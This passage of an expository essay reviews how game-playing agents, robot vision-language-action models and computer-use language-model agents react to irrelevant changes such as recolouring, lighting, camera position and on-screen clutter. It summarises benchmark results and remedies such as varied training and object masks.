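| Pong: the opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
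| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Only the first five changes leave the best actions unchanged. Stopping the cars changes the transition probabilities, and removing the enemy monkeys in Kangaroo removes a source of points. The player is a mother kangaroo who can punch monkeys, collect fruit or climb to her joey. The agents had learned to prefer fighting to rescuing the joey, and without monkeys they scored nothing. This is a serious failure to adapt, but it doesn't show agents reacting to an irrelevant feature.

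The recolourings show that such reactions can be severe and hard to predict. PPO played Breakout as well as before when the blocks were red, but could hardly play when the paddle and ball were red. In the recoloured River Raid, it scored 368, well below the 1,476 scored by an agent pressing buttons at random.

A new colour may hide information from an agent. The PPO agent receives small greyscale images, so it sees a colour change only as a change in brightness, and two colours that look different to a person may turn into similar greys. If the ball became invisible, the recolouring would no longer be harmless. This is unlikely in Breakout, since IMPALA still scored 76 with the red ball. In Boxing, every agent that learned from pixels dropped to about zero, so the scores alone don't rule out that the new colours hid information.

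The human study tested whether the variations were harder than the originals. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for another 15 minutes and one variation for 15. Scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars now chased the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new.

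These results support the claim that most of the changes were easy to cope with. Part of the improvement may come from practice, though, because everyone played the variation last. People could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed. The people were also often poor players. Even after losing three quarters of its score in the recoloured Breakout, IMPALA scored 76, compared with about 10 for people.

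These results don't refute the theorem, which only describes what the best actions are. A counterexample would be a recolouring that changed the best actions even though the agent could still identify every object. The tests contradict the assumption that the agent chooses an optimal action in every state, including states with colours it has never encountered. A high score is weaker evidence for that assumption than it seems. For example, PPO's score of 99 out of a possible 100 in Boxing shows only that it played almost perfectly in the states it reached with the original colours.

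### Robots in redecorated rooms

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and measured how often ten such models still succeeded. The table shows success rates for five of them, in percent.

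| Model | Original | New background | New lighting | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 4.3 |

Changing the textures on the walls, floor or table doesn't affect which movement is best. Neither does changing the lighting, as long as the robot can still make out the objects. On the same tasks, new background textures barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance, while OpenVLA lost two thirds of its successes.

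Moving the camera, by contrast, changes which movement is right for a given image, even though the bowl is in the same place and the arm should still move as before. A robot that learned with a fixed camera has to work out that the viewpoint has changed. A planner that receives the bowl's coordinates directly wouldn't have this problem.

The wrist camera helps with lighting and viewpoint because it gives the robot a close view of its gripper and the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero.

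Fei and colleagues also changed the layout of the objects. Adding unrelated objects had very little effect on five of the ten models, while moving the target object sharply reduced success. An unrelated object doesn't change the best movement if it is out of the arm's way, but a moved target requires a new movement, so a robot that repeats its old one will fail.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that trained robots ignored changes that should have affected their behavior. When a bottle of salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up was removed, the robot reached for the empty spot where it usually stood. When the instruction was replaced with random letters, the robot made almost the same movements as before. The OpenVLA and π0 models failed completely once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond roughly 0.4.

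A network's effective F_P can therefore be too small as well as too large. If a robot repeats its old movements after an object is removed, that is evidence that its behaviour is the same, but not that the object was irrelevant, since a robot that keeps grasping for the missing object has also kept its policy.

A more recent test needs careful reading. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tried 22 kinds of disturbance on seven models, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% in undisturbed runs to an average of between 40% and 63% in disturbed ones. These are the success rates for π0.5, which succeeded in 97% of the undisturbed runs:

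| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Shadows | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Unrelated objects | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| Moved camera | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |

In the first column, the robot failed almost a quarter of the time after a barely noticeable change in brightness, and no more often after a much bigger one. It failed less often with five unrelated objects than with one. Success also fell to about 74% with slight image compression and with slight sensor noise. Such similar losses suggest that something common to all the disturbed runs, rather than the individual changes, caused many of the failures.

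Comparing different strengths of the same change avoids this problem. π0.5's performance barely changes as brightness and shadows vary more, but it clearly gets worse as the camera moves further. Lighting does affect UniVLA, whose success rate fell from 56% to 45% as the change in brightness grew, and from 52.5% to 37% as the shadows became stronger.

### Language-model agents and cluttered screens

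Language-model agents that operate computers face similar changes whenever a website alters its design or shows an advertisement. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such agents on web and phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of interference. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition, and the task counted as completed if at least one attempt succeeded.

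All seven agents completed fewer tasks with interference. The best agent's completion rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The largest relative drop was 78.6%, for a phone agent that went from 40.0% to 8.6%, but there were only 35 phone tasks, so it completed 3 instead of 14.

Much of the interference changes the best action. The agent has to close a pop-up that covers a button, and it has to wait when a page loads slowly. Wu and colleagues found that timing problems reduced completion by 35.3% and visual interference by 16.0%. Even the visual category includes overlays that obstruct the agent. Two of the purest changes in appearance, "Blur Grayscale" and "Night Washout", had almost no effect on completion.

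This is encouraging, but an agent can complete the same task in a different way. The researchers counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn a run with interference into the corresponding run without it, then divided by the number of steps in the run without interference. When both runs succeeded, the average was still 0.81, or about eight edits for a ten-step task.

Some of that difference is probably chance, since these agents vary from run to run. Wu and colleagues didn't report how much two undisturbed runs differ from each other. But with added shadows, successful runs differed by only 0.24, so chance may well account for less than a third of the average, if the tasks were comparable.

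These hidden differences matter to a designer who wants to prevent side effects, because a new way of reaching the goal may cause new damage. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of its runs without interference, but in only 78.6% of its runs with it. GPT-5.5 judged all the runs, and in a trial its safety judgments matched those of human judges 97% of the time.

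### Training away the reaction

The obvious remedy is to vary the irrelevant features during training. In the Pong example, an agent that gives the ball's height a weight of 0.2 and the opponent's height a weight of 0.8 loses no points as long as the two heights match. If the opponent stands still in half of the training games, that agent starts to lose points, while an agent with weights of 1 and 0 does not. The agent can then learn from the reward to watch the ball.

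Fei and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA-OFT, using more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes. Other researchers have tried to build the right kind of indifference into the model. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a robot that expresses its movements relative to what it currently observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. Moving towards a handle can then look much the same to the network wherever the handle is. *ΔWAM* (2026) instead changes the training, so that errors count for more if they bear on the robot's actions. These are their success rates on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, in percent:

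| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with varied training | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 58.4 |
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 | 96.2 |

Only the first two columns come close to isolating the effect of a remedy, because the others involve different models. Varied training helped by far the most with camera changes, raising success by 37 points. But the training scenes were generated with the same tools as the test scenes, so the result shows that the robot can learn to handle a type of change it has practised, and is weaker evidence about changes that nobody thought to include.

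Testing one change at a time can also make an agent seem more robust than it is. Suppose a robot normally succeeds 97% of the time, and new lighting or a new background alone reduces this to 80%. If the two effects were independent, each would multiply the success rate by 0.80/0.97, so we would expect 0.80 × 0.80/0.97 = 66% with both. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 trials for each condition and found that its success rates under pairs of changes were consistently lower than independent effects would predict.

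Another remedy is to remove the irrelevant feature from the input. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that received simple masks showing where the objects were, without their colours. Recolouring then had almost no effect:

| Game and change | PPO with images | PPO with object masks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
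| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong: the opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing: the players swap starting positions | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 |

The lower starting scores in Breakout and River Raid may be partly due to shorter training, as the agents with masks trained for only 40 million frames. The masks take colour out of the effective F_P, but they leave in the positions of all the objects. An agent can still rely on the wrong positions, which may be why the agents with masks did so badly when the two boxers swapped places. In a real room, the robot would also need a way to find the objects, and if it used another neural network for this, that network may itself react to the lighting.

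### Searching for changes that matter

A user can't list everything in a network's effective F_P by reading its specifications, but a systematic search can find some of it. The AI designer in *EnvHarness* looks for changes that expose another agent's weaknesses, in order to train it on them. It works in a loop:

1. It watches the agent attempt a task several times.
2. It diagnoses a weakness from the successes and failures.
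3. It writes a change to the environment that targets this weakness.
4. It tests the change on new attempts and revises or rejects it if necessary.

If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the AI altering the environment might hide the mug in a drawer, cut the description of the room to two sentences, or add a second task at the end. Agents trained on the altered environments did up to 9.0 percentage points better on new tasks than agents trained on the originals.

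Most of these changes alter the best actions. For example, an agent has to open the drawer to get the mug. A designer could find out what an agent wrongly reacts to by running the same kind of search but allowing only changes that meet the theorem's conditions, such as repainting the drawer or placing a vase well out of the way. Any reaction would then reveal a feature that is in the agent's effective F_P but shouldn't be. The designer would have to compare the results with repeated runs in the unaltered room, because an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes take a different route even when nothing has changed.
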